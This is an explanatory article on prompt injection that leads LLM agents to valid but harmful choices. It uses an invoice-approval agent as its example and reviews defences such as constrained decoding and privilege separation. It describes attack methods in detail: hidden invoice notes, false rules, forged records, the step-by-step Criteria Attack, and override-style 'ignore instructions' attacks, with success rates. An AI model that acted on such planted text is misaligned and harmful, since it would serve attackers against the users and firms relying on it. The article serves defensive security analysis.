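# Prompt injection that leads a model to a valid but harmful choice

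## What is a valid but harmful choice?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Someone without authority over the model puts text where the model will read it, and that text changes what the model does. The cases that make the news tend to be dramatic, such as an assistant forwarding private email to a stranger or running a stranger's code. But much of the everyday work that companies give models is choosing from a fixed list, such as a label for a complaint, a tool from a menu, or a customer record to act on. Ordinary software then checks that the choice is on the list and carries it out.

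A valid but harmful choice is an answer that follows every format and permission rule but serves an attacker instead of the user. For example, a model might choose a label from the allowed list or a record that exists, but the wrong one, because an attacker manipulated the model.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, each with its own number) and computes which token is likely to come next. That one sequence has to contain everything the model needs for its job: the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents fetched by a search, and tool results (data returned by tools such as an email reader or a database). In retrieval-augmented generation, a common arrangement, an application fetches documents by search, adds them to the sequence and has the model answer from them.

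OpenAI (2025) published the exact message layout for its gpt-oss models. Each message opens with a special token (number 200006 in the vocabulary), followed by a header that names a role, then the content, then a closing token. The role can be system, developer, user, tool, or assistant, with assistant used for the model's own output. In the documentation's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The system message, the developer's tool definitions, the user's question, the model's reasoning, its request to a weather tool, and the tool's reply (sunny, 20 degrees) are joined in that order into a single string. The string ends with an open assistant header, where the model starts writing.

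The roles are ranked, with system first, then developer, user and tool results. But nothing in the sequence enforces this ranking, so it holds only as far as the model has been trained to follow it. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes such training. The company builds conversations in which a lower-ranked message contradicts a higher-ranked one, and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. This training raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.76 to 0.91 on one test of conflicts between developer and user, and from 0.84 to 0.95 on another of conflicts between system and user. These are good gains, but a trained tendency to follow the ranking is different in kind from file permissions, which an operating system is expected to enforce every time.

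*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, for example, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database engine can't confuse the two. They can't apply the same fix to a language model, because all it does is predict the next token. David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can manipulate into using its powers.

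Role markers do not reliably keep a model from mistaking a tool result for a user's message, even though the provider's software writes them and an attacker who controls a web page cannot change the marker that identifies the page as a tool result. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how models internally represent the source of a piece of text. It found that style outweighs the marker, so models represent text that sounds like a user as user text even inside a tool result. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the paper's measure of this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

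### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is complete. To open a file or move money, the model must write a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and the values to give it, and ordinary software then runs the tool. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard.

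Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, set out the loop roughly like this:

1. The context (the sequence the model will read) starts with the developer's system prompt, which describes the tools and sets guidelines. The user's request goes in after it.
2. The agent software sends the whole context to the model.
3. The model returns either a tool call or a final answer.
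4. If it is a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the context.
5. The software goes back to step 2, and keeps going until the model gives a final answer.

Text that enters at step 4 normally stays for the later passes, so a sentence in the first email an agent opens can affect a decision four tool calls later. After a few passes, outsiders may well have written most of what the model is reading. In *AutoDojo*, a benchmark that generates attacks on agents, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore trust the user, the model and the software that runs the tools, but not what the tools return, because the agent cannot tell from the text alone whether an adversary wrote it.

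### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text that overrides the developer's instructions. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro showed in 2022 that such text could make GPT-3 and applications built on it abandon their task or reveal their hidden instructions.

Indirect prompt injection reaches the model through material it reads while working for an honest user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of it, with demonstrations against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools. The routes they listed were a web page that a search will turn up, an email to the victim, a snippet that the victim copies and pastes, and text inside an image. The harms they listed included data theft, fraud, malware, loss of service and manipulated content. Manipulated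 content is the closest precedent for the valid but harmful choice. In this case, a person relies on the model for information, and the attacker gets it to summarise a document wrongly or leave out a source, without causing a crash or a data leak.

Jailbreaking, unlike prompt injection, attacks the model's own safety training to get it to produce something its maker wants it to refuse. Simon Willison (2024), who popularised the term "prompt injection", has complained that people confuse the two. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text.

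An attacker can combine prompt injection with jailbreaking, but a valid but harmful choice usually requires no jailbreak. A model that approves payments routinely writes "pay", and safety training doesn't teach it to refuse. This may make the attack easier. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark that *AutoDojo* builds on, found that attacks rarely worked when the goal was conspicuously sensitive, such as emailing out an authentication code. That finding is only weak evidence because it comes from 2024 models.

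### The invoice agent

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record. If they agree, it should answer "pay". If the amounts differ, it should answer "hold", and a clerk takes over. If there was no order, it should answer "reject". It also returns one of 500 vendor records, and the payment software takes the bank account from that record. That makes 3 × 500 = 1,500 permitted answers, only one of which is right for a given invoice. The company wrote the agent's instructions, but the text of the invoice comes from outside.

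*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build working agents, includes an ordinary accounting task at an invented company, in which the agent must flag supplier invoices that a person should review. The agent is scored on 60 invoices. An attacker would want it to miss a bad invoice. That is also the costly error for an accounts department, so part of the score depends only on how many of the bad invoices the agent catches.

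In a run with no prompt injection, the agent opens an invoice from vendor 217, a packaging supplier, for 46 pallets at €400 each, €18,400 in all. It looks up the order, which is for 46 pallets, and then the delivery record, which shows 40. The supplier has billed €2,400 too much, so the agent returns "hold" and the vendor number, 217, and a clerk phones the supplier.

**In an attacked run**, the invoice has the same figures, plus a few lines in the notes at the bottom, perhaps in white type that no clerk would notice. The agent makes the same three lookups. It returns "pay" and vendor 217, and €18,400 is paid.

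These checks all pass in the attacked run:

- The answer fits the schema, the formal description of the fields, types and permitted values an answer must have.
- "Pay" is one of the three permitted decisions.
- Vendor 217 is one of the 500 records, and is even the right supplier for this invoice.
- The agent has permission to approve payments, and it called only its own tools, in the usual order.
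- The money goes to the bank account that the company already had on file.

With constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema, the first three checks could not have failed. None of the five checks compares "pay" with the gap between 46 and 40, which is the job the company gave the model.

The fixed menu does limit the attacker. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes a scenario in which hidden text in an invoice makes an assistant replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. The invoice agent here cannot do that because it has no field for an account number. At worst it can name another of the 500 records, which helps only an attacker who is already on file as a supplier or has found a way to be added.

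How much the choice left to the model matters depends on what it controls. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers a smaller set of options, in which a model only marks whether files are invoices. A malicious file can still cause the model to mark it as an invoice, but the paper points out that the attacker could have got the same result by replacing the file with an actual invoice. That argument is fair for marking files, but it doesn't apply to payments, because an accurate invoice wouldn't get a supplier paid for six pallets that never arrived.

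In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested a case quite close to this one. They used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to build a shopping agent on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which digital signatures protect each stage of a purchase that an agent makes for someone: what the buyer wants, what is in the cart, and the payment. They asked the agent for outdoor basketball shoes. When they planted text in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without the text. The signatures stayed valid because they protect a purchase from changes after approval, and the planted text had affected the ranking before then. Ten trials of a single request is a small test (ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 69%). In this version of the protocol, the buyer also has to approve the cart, so an attentive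 buyer might catch the swap.

### Four ways to turn "hold" into "pay"

The notes at the bottom of the invoice could do their work in any of four ways.

- **An order:** the notes tell the model to approve the invoice, and the model obeys, which is instruction injection.
- **A false rule:** the notes state that the company treats any shortfall under 15% as a match, and the model applies that rule to the six missing pallets, much as the models in *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) took on bogus criteria for what counts as spam.
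- **False facts:** the notes state that the other six pallets came on a second lorry, and the model believes it.
- **An imitation of trusted data:** the notes contain something that looks like an entry from the warehouse's own system, with 46 pallets received, and the model takes it for a genuine one.

Only with an order does the attacker try to make the model abandon its task. Choi and colleagues define instruction injection as a case where the model's output is almost what it would have been if the attacker's text had been part of the instructions. When the attacker uses a false rule, a false fact or a forged record, the model keeps doing what the user asked but gets the wrong answer.

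It is hard to say where prompt injection begins, because the agent reads an invoice in order to let it affect the decision, and a supplier who lies about a second lorry could fool a clerk too. The most workable line seems to be authority. The supplier has the authority to state what it is billing for, but not to set the company's payment rules or speak for the company's warehouse. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to sellers whose product pages steer a shopper's assistant, arguing that permission to publish the page does not include authority to direct the assistant. In that setting, the resulting recommendation can serve the seller's purpose even when it is relevant, factually grounded and within the agent's permissions, so a valid but harmful choice need not involve a false statement.

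### Attack success rate and utility

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as the study defines it. If a tester plants text in 200 invoices that deserve "hold" and the agent answers "pay" to 30 of them, the rate is 15%. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that a system completes correctly. Neither number means much without the other, because an agent that holds every invoice has an attack success rate of zero but also holds the invoices it should pay.

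In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti and colleagues measure utility in two ways. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The benchmark pairs 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a text file, with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Short programs check what changed in the simulated bank or mailbox to determine whether the user's task or the attacker's goal was achieved. The designers avoided using another language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

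An agent that picks from a fixed set of answers will sometimes pick the one the attacker wants by mistake, a problem that these benchmarks mostly avoid. In *AgentDojo*, a typical attacker's goal is to send money to the attacker's account, which an agent would hardly ever do by accident. But if an invoice agent wrongly pays 4% of clean invoices that deserve "hold", then a 15% success rate under attack means that the planted text added about 11 points. A study of labels or rankings therefore needs a run without the attack for comparison, as Debi and colleagues had.

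The rate also depends on how much the user leaves to outside content. Ma and colleagues sorted *AgentDojo*'s tasks into three groups: those where the user specifies the action and every detail, those where the agent must read details such as an amount from a file, and those where the content determines the action itself. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, a standard hand-written attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the content determined the action, and in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases in the other two groups. The invoice agent is among the more exposed cases, because the company has left open whether to pay. The model matters at least as much. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, also undefended, the same attack succeeded 0.3% of the time.

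## What does checking the form of an answer guarantee?

The invoice agent's wrong answer passed the schema check, and with constrained decoding it could not have failed. This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the form of the answer.

Developers usually write a schema in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing JSON, the text format that programs commonly use to exchange data. The invoice agent's schema would have one field for the decision and one for the vendor number, so an answer might be `{"decision": "hold", "vendor": 217}`.

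### Blocking the tokens that break the schema

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is writing. It repeats four steps for each token:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. A separate program, which tracks what the model has written so far, works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer.
3. That program sets the probability of every other token to zero (this is called masking) and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
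4. The software picks a token from those that remain and adds it to the answer.

*Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example of a simple JSON grammar in which only a quotation mark or a closing brace can follow an opening brace. The invoice schema is stricter. It fixes the braces, field names and punctuation, so the model has a choice in only two places.

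Suppose that each decision is a single token, and that the model has just reached the point where it must write one. The probabilities might look like this:

| Next token | Clean invoice, before masking | Clean invoice, after masking | Planted notes, before masking | Planted notes, after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| pay | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| reject | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
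| anything else | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Masking divides each permitted option's probability by the same total (0.80 here), so the odds between the options don't change. Both before and after masking, "hold" is 18 times as likely as "pay" on the clean invoice, and "pay" is about five times as likely as "hold" with the planted notes. The attacker's text shifts the odds in step 1, and steps 2 to 4 don't reverse that shift.

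Alpay and Senturk (2026) proved in *Attention Meets Reachability* that every answer completed under this procedure fits the grammar. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the guarantee concerns the decoding procedure and doesn't cover whether the model ever finishes or whether the result is correct.

Masking can also change which valid answer comes out, even without an attacker. Alpay and Senturk give a toy case with two permitted answers, "a" and "ba". Their model starts with "b" 40% of the time, and would then continue with something invalid 99% of the time. The mask forces it to finish "ba", so "ba" comes out 40% of the time. If the model wrote freely and someone discarded the invalid answers, "ba" would make up only about 6% of the rest. This effect is probably small with three short labels, but it might be larger with a list of long option names.

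Commercial guarantees have a few more gaps. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for this feature in Claude, lists three ways an answer can miss the schema: the model refuses on safety grounds, the answer hits a length limit, or an option comes back with different capitalization. The service also rejects schemas that set a minimum or maximum for a number, so a developer who wants to cap payments at €20,000 has to enforce the limit elsewhere. The grammar applies only to the final answer, so planted notes can still sway the model's decision in any reasoning it writes first.

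All this assumes that the developer wrote the schema. A schema written by an attacker is itself a risk, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*.

### Valid answers that are wrong anyway

Models often return correctly formatted answers with the wrong contents, even when no attacker is involved. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, had four open models turn 300 restaurant orders into structured data, once with the schema only described in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. The orders involved allergies, dietary rules, dishes that weren't on the menu, and requests such as two bowls with avocado in only one.

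The output of the strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, fit the schema every time, with or without enforcement. The model got 83.0% of orders exactly right without enforcement and 81.3% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Qwen3-30B's output also fit the schema every time, but the model got about 31% of orders right. When a customer who had ruled out dairy asked for cheese sauce on the fries, Qwen3-30B accepted the order.

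Li's scoring is strict (leaving out a default size counts as an error), and all four models were well behind the best models in 2026. With the enforced schema, gpt-oss-120b never made the more serious mistake of accepting an order that the restaurant should not carry out, while the small Gemma-2-2B did so in 41.7% of cases. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), a larger comparison, also found that even models that fit the schema more than 97% of the time got 17–31% of the individual values wrong.

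Enforcing a schema might make some errors harder to notice. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that, in small models, enforcement shifted errors towards wrong answers in the right format. A program can catch a malformed answer and ask again, but a format check won't catch a wrong answer that fits the schema. Li, however, found that for Llama-3.1-8B, enforcement raised the share of answers that fit the schema from 68.7% to 100% and cut unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%. So it makes sense to keep the schema and also check the answer against something else, such as the menu or, for the invoice agent, the warehouse's delivery record.

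### One bit and €18,400

Information theory measures a choice in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of 1,500 valid answers takes log₂ 1,500, or about 10.6 bits, with about 1.6 for the decision and 9 for the vendor number. *Decode-Time Grammars* similarly measures the freedom that a mask leaves by adding up the logarithm of the number of permitted tokens at each step.

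An attacker can move very little information in 10.6 bits. A 16-digit card number takes about 53 bits, so an agent would have to return at least six answers to leak one. An answer this small also has no room for new instructions to another model. For this reason, OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed schemas and lists of options between an agent's steps, but it warns that structured outputs and isolation "greatly reduce, but don't fully remove" the risk.

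An attacker who changes the model's answer from "hold" to "pay" controls only one bit of information. On this invoice, that change releases €18,400, and on an invoice a hundred times larger it would release €1.84 million. The number of valid answers limits how much information an attacker can send through them, but the size of the loss depends on what the payment software does with the answer.

A tighter schema doesn't solve this. The company could take the vendor number from its own purchase order, leaving the model with three possible answers instead of 1,500. That would stop an attacker from diverting the payment to another supplier on file. But the schema would still have to allow both "hold" and "pay", because the agent's job is to choose between them.

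### Keeping the planner away from the text

A narrow channel is more useful between two models, where it can protect the model that has tools from untrusted text that the other model has read. Willison (2023) proposed a dual-model design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A planner model has tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes things between them.

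To summarise a user's latest email, the system would work like this:

1. The planner asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under a name, such as variable 1.
2. The planner asks for a summary of variable 1. The controller gives the actual email to the quarantined model, and stores the summary as variable 2.
3. The planner asks the controller to show variable 2 to the user.

The planner handles only the names of the variables. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may well try to obey it, but it has no means of deleting anything. Willison called the idea "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also offers no protection when a user pastes an attacker's text into their own request.

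The invoice agent's planner has to choose between "pay" and "hold" based on what the invoice contains, which it can't do if it has only a variable name. Willison's design allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to sort text into fixed categories. The controller can check that the output is one of those categories and then show it to the planner.

### Letting numbers and labels through

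*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) develops a broader version of that exception. The quarantined model may send the planner four types of data: integers, floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part), booleans (true or false), and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. It can't send free text. The developer may combine several values into what the researchers call a handoff, and constrained decoding makes the quarantined model follow the handoff's format. Lists of values have to be short because a long enough list of numbers could encode a message.

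The reasoning is that none of these types can hold a command. The number 46 contains no instruction for the planner, and the developer wrote every phrase on the list of options. The planner's messages to the quarantined model need no restrictions, because that model can't act on them.

The researchers built an ordinary agent and a protected one for each of three jobs. They then measured the agents' utility without an attack and how often one kind of planted text succeeded.

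In the shopping task, the agent had to find and buy a product matching a request in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. The attacker added a false warning to one review of the right product to make the agent leave the page and buy something else. In the protected version, the quarantined model gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The planner received the median of each score and the number of reviews.

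In 100 simulated conversations, a calendar agent exchanged emails with another person to find a meeting time. That person was the attacker and asked for private details from the user's calendar. In the protected version, the planner saw only a list of proposed times, each from a fixed set of slots. The meeting description went into the calendar as a variable that the planner couldn't read.

The agent had to fix 180 real bugs in open-source software, working from user reports. Each report also contained an attacker's request for an unrelated file. In the protected version, the quarantined model read the report and returned the type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and the files and line numbers to look at. A separate model used this information to write three plans without seeing the report. A quarantined judge then read the report and returned the number of the best plan.

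| Job and model | Utility, ordinary agent | Utility, protected agent | Attack success, ordinary agent | Attack success, protected agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The protection reduces performance most clearly in bug fixing, where the protected agent repaired about 42 fewer of the 180 faults. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to how much a programmer learns from the wording of a bug report, which is plausible. The protection appears not to reduce performance in shopping, but I would not rely much on that result.

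WebShop has no reviews of its own, so the researchers generated them with GPT-4o. WebShop grades a purchase on the product's features and price, so an agent could lose most of what the reviews contained and still score about the same.

The zeros follow from the design, because the planner never receives the planted text. But all three attacks planted orders aimed at the agent's actions. None tried to make the quarantined model return a wrong number or label, which the design does not prevent.

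### What a number can still carry

The quarantined model reads every review in full, so planted text can still affect the score it returns. Suppose a product has nine honest reviews that each deserve a 3 for support, and an attacker adds three reviews that get the quarantined model to return a 10. The mean rises from 3 to (9 × 3 + 3 × 10) / 12 = 4.75. The median stays at 3, because the two middle scores both come from honest reviews.

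The median changes only when the attacker plants at least as many reviews as everyone else has written. Against nine honest 3s, nine planted 10s raise it to 6.5, and ten raise it to 10. If a product has a single honest 3, one planted 10 raises the median to 6.5, which is presumably why the planner also receives the number of reviews.

An attacker who can post nine reviews could also just write nine glowing ones, much like the attacker in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* who swaps in a real invoice. The same paper considers software that screens job applicants. If a separate quarantined model scores each résumé, text planted in one can't damage the other candidates. This is safer than giving one model all the résumés, but the planted text can still get its own candidate credited with many years of experience.

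The invoice agent can't take a median, because it has only one invoice. Its safety depends on what the quarantined model has to return. If the quarantined model returns the number of pallets billed, the planner receives 46, compares it with the 40 in the delivery record, and answers "hold". Planted notes could make the quarantined model return 40 instead, and the comparison would pass. That does no harm if the company pays the €16,000 it owes for the 40 pallets it checked. But if the payment software uses the total printed on the invoice, the company loses €2,400.

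If the developer adds a true-or-false field for whether the supplier has explained any shortfall, the story about a second lorry sets it to "true", and the planner may pay the full amount. A boolean meets the type rule as well as an integer does, but this one lets the supplier's text influence the answer to a question that only the warehouse can answer.

### Do false inputs count as prompt injection?

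Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They describe prompt injection as input that makes a model deviate from its task. They exclude attempts to mislead the model with "incorrect/bogus inputs" because a misled model is still doing the task it was given. They grant that such attacks can cause harm, but call them "arguably distinct from prompt injection".

*On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of attacks whose goals are close to the user's task, also defines prompt injection as requiring an instruction that the attacker wrote and placed in untrusted content. The content may otherwise supply information and even guidance for the task, as long as it doesn't authorise a departure from what the user asked.

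There are good reasons to use a narrow definition of attack that excludes statements that are merely false. If every false statement counted, a defence would have to establish whether each invoice was true, and a designer can't prove that a supplier is honest in the way they can prove that no free text reaches the planner. The narrow definition also makes experiments cleaner, because a researcher can insert an instruction, leave the rest of the document unchanged, and compare the results.

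OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses the term more broadly, describing prompt injection as a kind of social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving something away or doing something unwise. In one example, an apartment listing tricks an assistant into recommending that apartment over better matches, which is a valid but harmful choice. In another, an email uses misinformation to get an agent to find and share the user's bank statements.

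According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering more than blunt commands. The post describes a 2025 email, written as a routine follow-up about staff changes, that worked against ChatGPT 50% of the time in testing with one particular user request. Filtering out such a message is much like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting the damage a misled agent can do, much as a company caps the refunds a support worker can give. OpenAI's use of the term "prompt injection" isn't entirely settled, though, since the same post opens by describing prompt injections as instructions placed in external content.

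Some attacks are hard to classify as either a bogus input or a change of task. The bogus spam criteria in *Reasoning Hijacking* succeed if they flip the label without explicitly instructing the model to change its task. The model is still sorting spam from ordinary mail, so by Jacob and colleagues' reasoning the attack might count as a bogus input. But the model is also applying rules that nobody with authority gave it, which looks a lot like a change of task.

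*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that disagreements about how well defences work are often disagreements about the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can do and what needs protecting. That seems right here, since both sides accept that a lie can do damage. The narrow definition suits a proof about what reaches the planner, but it is a poor guide for a company deciding whether to let an agent pay its suppliers. Under that definition, the attack success rate can be 0% even if the agent accepts the false claim about the second lorry. *Adaptive Evaluation* includes the integrity of payments in what needs protecting, so by its standard a wrongly approved invoice is a failure whether the notes contained an order or a lie.

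## How can planted text change a decision without giving an order?

The invoice notes include the false rule that any shortfall under 15% counts as a match. This rule contains no order, but an agent that accepts it still compares 46 pallets with 40, calculates a shortfall of 13%, and answers "pay" because 13 is less than 15.

Yuansen Liu, Yixuan Tang and Anthony Tung, of the National University of Singapore, call this reasoning hijacking. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, they define it by three conditions:

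1. The instruction that sets the task doesn't change.
2. No planted text directly commands a label or a different task.
3. The model's final label differs from the one it gives without the planted text.

In one example, an assistant filters email. A spam message includes a line announcing that, after an update, only emails with active links count as spam. The message has no links, so the assistant marks it as safe.

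The second condition is the hardest to apply, because a rule that every email without links is safe is close to an order to label those emails safe.

### Building a false rule

The researchers automated the idea as the Criteria Attack, in which a second model writes a false rule to fit each item. To get a spam email past a filter, it works like this:

1. The attacker's model reads a collection of labelled emails and lists reasons for each label. For spam, these include a generic greeting, urgent requests for action, and odd spelling.
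2. Software sorts the reasons into 20 groups of similar ones and keeps a typical reason from each.
3. The attacker's model checks the email against the reasons for calling something spam, and picks two that don't apply to it.
4. The attacker adds text to the end of the email that presents those two reasons as the full definition of spam, reasons through them step by step, and concludes that the email isn't spam.

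Each of the 20 reasons fairly describes a lot of spam, but the attack turns them all into requirements, and almost any item will fail a few requirements of that kind. If each reason applied to 80% of spam emails, independently of the others, only about 1% of spam (0.8²⁰) would meet all 20, and about 93% would fail at least two.

In one published case, a reviewer called a film the worst they had ever seen and warned readers to avoid it. The planted text defined a negative review as one that complains about the plot and points out a lack of originality. The model Gemma-3-27B labelled the review positive, with the explanation that it only criticised technical aspects such as the graphics.

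An attacker could do the same to the invoice agent by using the notes to present two of the usual reasons for holding an invoice, an unknown supplier and a missing order number, as the only reasons. The invoice from vendor 217 has neither problem.

### How often it works

Liu, Tang and Tung tested the attack on 1,000 emails (spam or not), 1,000 Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) and 2,000 film reviews (positive or negative). Five open models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters each served as both attacker and victim: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral-3.2-24B, Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-20b. The attack success rate is the share of the victim's initially correct labels that became wrong after the attack.

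For comparison, they ran six older attacks that do give orders. The "combined" attack fakes a finished answer, then orders the model to ignore its instructions and output a specific label. The "topic" attack fakes a conversation that gradually leads up to the order, and is about twice as long as the Criteria Attack. The table has results for Gemma-3-27B, both with no defence and with a warning in the prompt that malicious users may try to change the instructions.

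| Attack | Comments, no defence | Comments, warning | Reviews, no defence | Reviews, warning | Spam, no defence | Spam, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 100% | 25.6% | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Topic | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 45.6% | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| Criteria | 93.7% | 94.2% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The warning is about instructions, and the Criteria Attack succeeded as often with it as without it. Two other defences, reminding the model not to follow commands in the data and repeating the task after the data, made no real difference either. Against the smaller Qwen3-4B, the Criteria Attack succeeded 78–93% of the time with no defence and 72–94% with one of the three defences. The topic attack succeeded every time against that model, with or without a defence, so a false rule isn't always the strongest attack.

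Every victim model lost more than 80% of its correct answers in at least one pairing of task and attacker. Gemma-3-27B was the most vulnerable overall, but the attack was unusually ineffective against gpt-oss-20b on toxic comments and against Qwen3-30B on film reviews.

An attacker doesn't need examples of the victim's data. When the researchers collected reasons from 1,000 model-generated emails, the attack's success rate against Gemma on real emails was 97.9%, slightly higher than before.

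### Which part of the text does the work?

The full attack ends by stating the wrong label, which sits awkwardly with the second condition of the definition. The researchers therefore tried several reduced versions. These are the results for spam detection with Gemma and no defence:

| Planted text | Correct labels flipped |
|---|---|
| Random filler, as long as the full attack | 30.7% |
| The false rule alone | 45.5% |
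| Rule and reasoning, using reasons picked at random | 89.9% |
| Rule and reasoning, without the stated conclusion | 92.3% |
| Full attack | 96.1% |

Removing both the conclusion and the tags that made the text look like a model's own thinking reduced the attack's effectiveness by only about four points, so the attack doesn't depend on naming a label.

The false rule alone, however, was a fairly weak attack in this test, beating random filler by only 15 points. The full text was a very strong attack, and most of its effect seems to come from the words around the rule, which point out that this particular email fails the rule and attribute the rule to the system's settings. That attribution is a false claim of authority, much like forged metadata.

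Filler flipped a surprising 30.7% of labels, possibly because meaningless text is itself a sign of spam (it was among the reasons the attacker's model collected) and may have made some honest emails look suspicious. The rule alone flipped more labels on the other two tasks, 54.8% for comments and 58.2% for reviews, but the researchers ran the filler test only on spam.

They also checked whether the model was still following its developer's instructions by adding a small request to the spam prompt, such as answering in a set JSON format or writing 1 and 0 in place of the labels. Under the Criteria Attack, 98% of Gemma's outputs still followed the JSON format, compared with at most 49% under the older attacks. A monitor that looks for a model abandoning its task would therefore catch many of the older attacks but almost no Criteria Attacks. Constrained decoding would have kept the format correct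 under every attack, so a company that uses it can't rely on broken formatting as a warning sign.

### Does written reasoning help or hurt?

Models often write out criteria before giving a judgement, even when nobody asks them to. Since a model predicts each token from everything before it, the judgement then depends partly on those criteria. Planted criteria are in the same sequence and look much the same, so the model may build on them as if it had written them. *Reasoning Hijacking* offers this explanation, which would make written reasoning a weakness.

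A test from November 2026 suggests the opposite. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that return a decision in a fraction of a second without writing any reasoning. Two were versions of TypeSafe AI's Jev, and the other two were from OpenAI and Microsoft. Each of 1,440 simulated web pages showed a few numbers and some buttons, and the model had to click the right answer to a sum or a comparison.

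An outsider's comment on the page made one of two kinds of false claim, neither of which was an order. Some comments said that a wrong answer had been verified. Others gave the numbers a false meaning. For example, if the page gave A as 2 and B as 3, the comment might say that they stood for −2 and −3, which would make A the larger.

The models averaged 91.0% on clean pages. In 81.2% of tasks, at least one of the two comments got the model to click the attacker's choice. False answers worked better on hard tasks, probably because the models couldn't do the sum in one step. False meanings worked better on easy tasks, where the models did correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers. *Reasoning Hijacking* reports a similar pattern across its 15 pairings of victim and task, where the attack tended to succeed more when the victim was more accurate to begin with (a correlation of 0.62).

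Li and colleagues used 48 of the tasks to compare OpenAI's fast model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, with the ordinary GPT-6 Luna, which has the same base model but can reason before answering. They told both to weigh outside claims against the page's own records. The fast model got 38.5% of the attacked pages right. GPT-6 Luna got 95.8% right with about 30 tokens of reasoning, but took 1.94 seconds instead of 0.29.

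Reasoning accounts for only part of that gap. GPT-6 Luna clicked the attacker's choice on 4.2% of attacked pages with reasoning on and 19.8% with it off, compared with 51.0% for the fast model.

The two studies are compatible if reasoning helps mainly when the model can check a claim against other information. The web pages still showed the true numbers, so the model could check claims against them. A spam filter has no official definition of spam to check against unless the developer supplies one, and the Criteria Attack also supplies ready-made reasoning. If this explanation is right, an invoice agent would be safer if its prompt included the company's actual rules for short deliveries, though neither study tested this.

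Asking for caution had mixed effects. For Jev 1.13, an instruction to weigh outside claims cut the success rate of false answers from 62.4% to 43.8% but raised that of false meanings from 60.7% to 66.7%. An instruction to ignore outside information worked much better, cutting the overall success rate for that model from 61.6% to 10.1%, but an agent that processes invoices can't follow it because it needs the information in the invoice.

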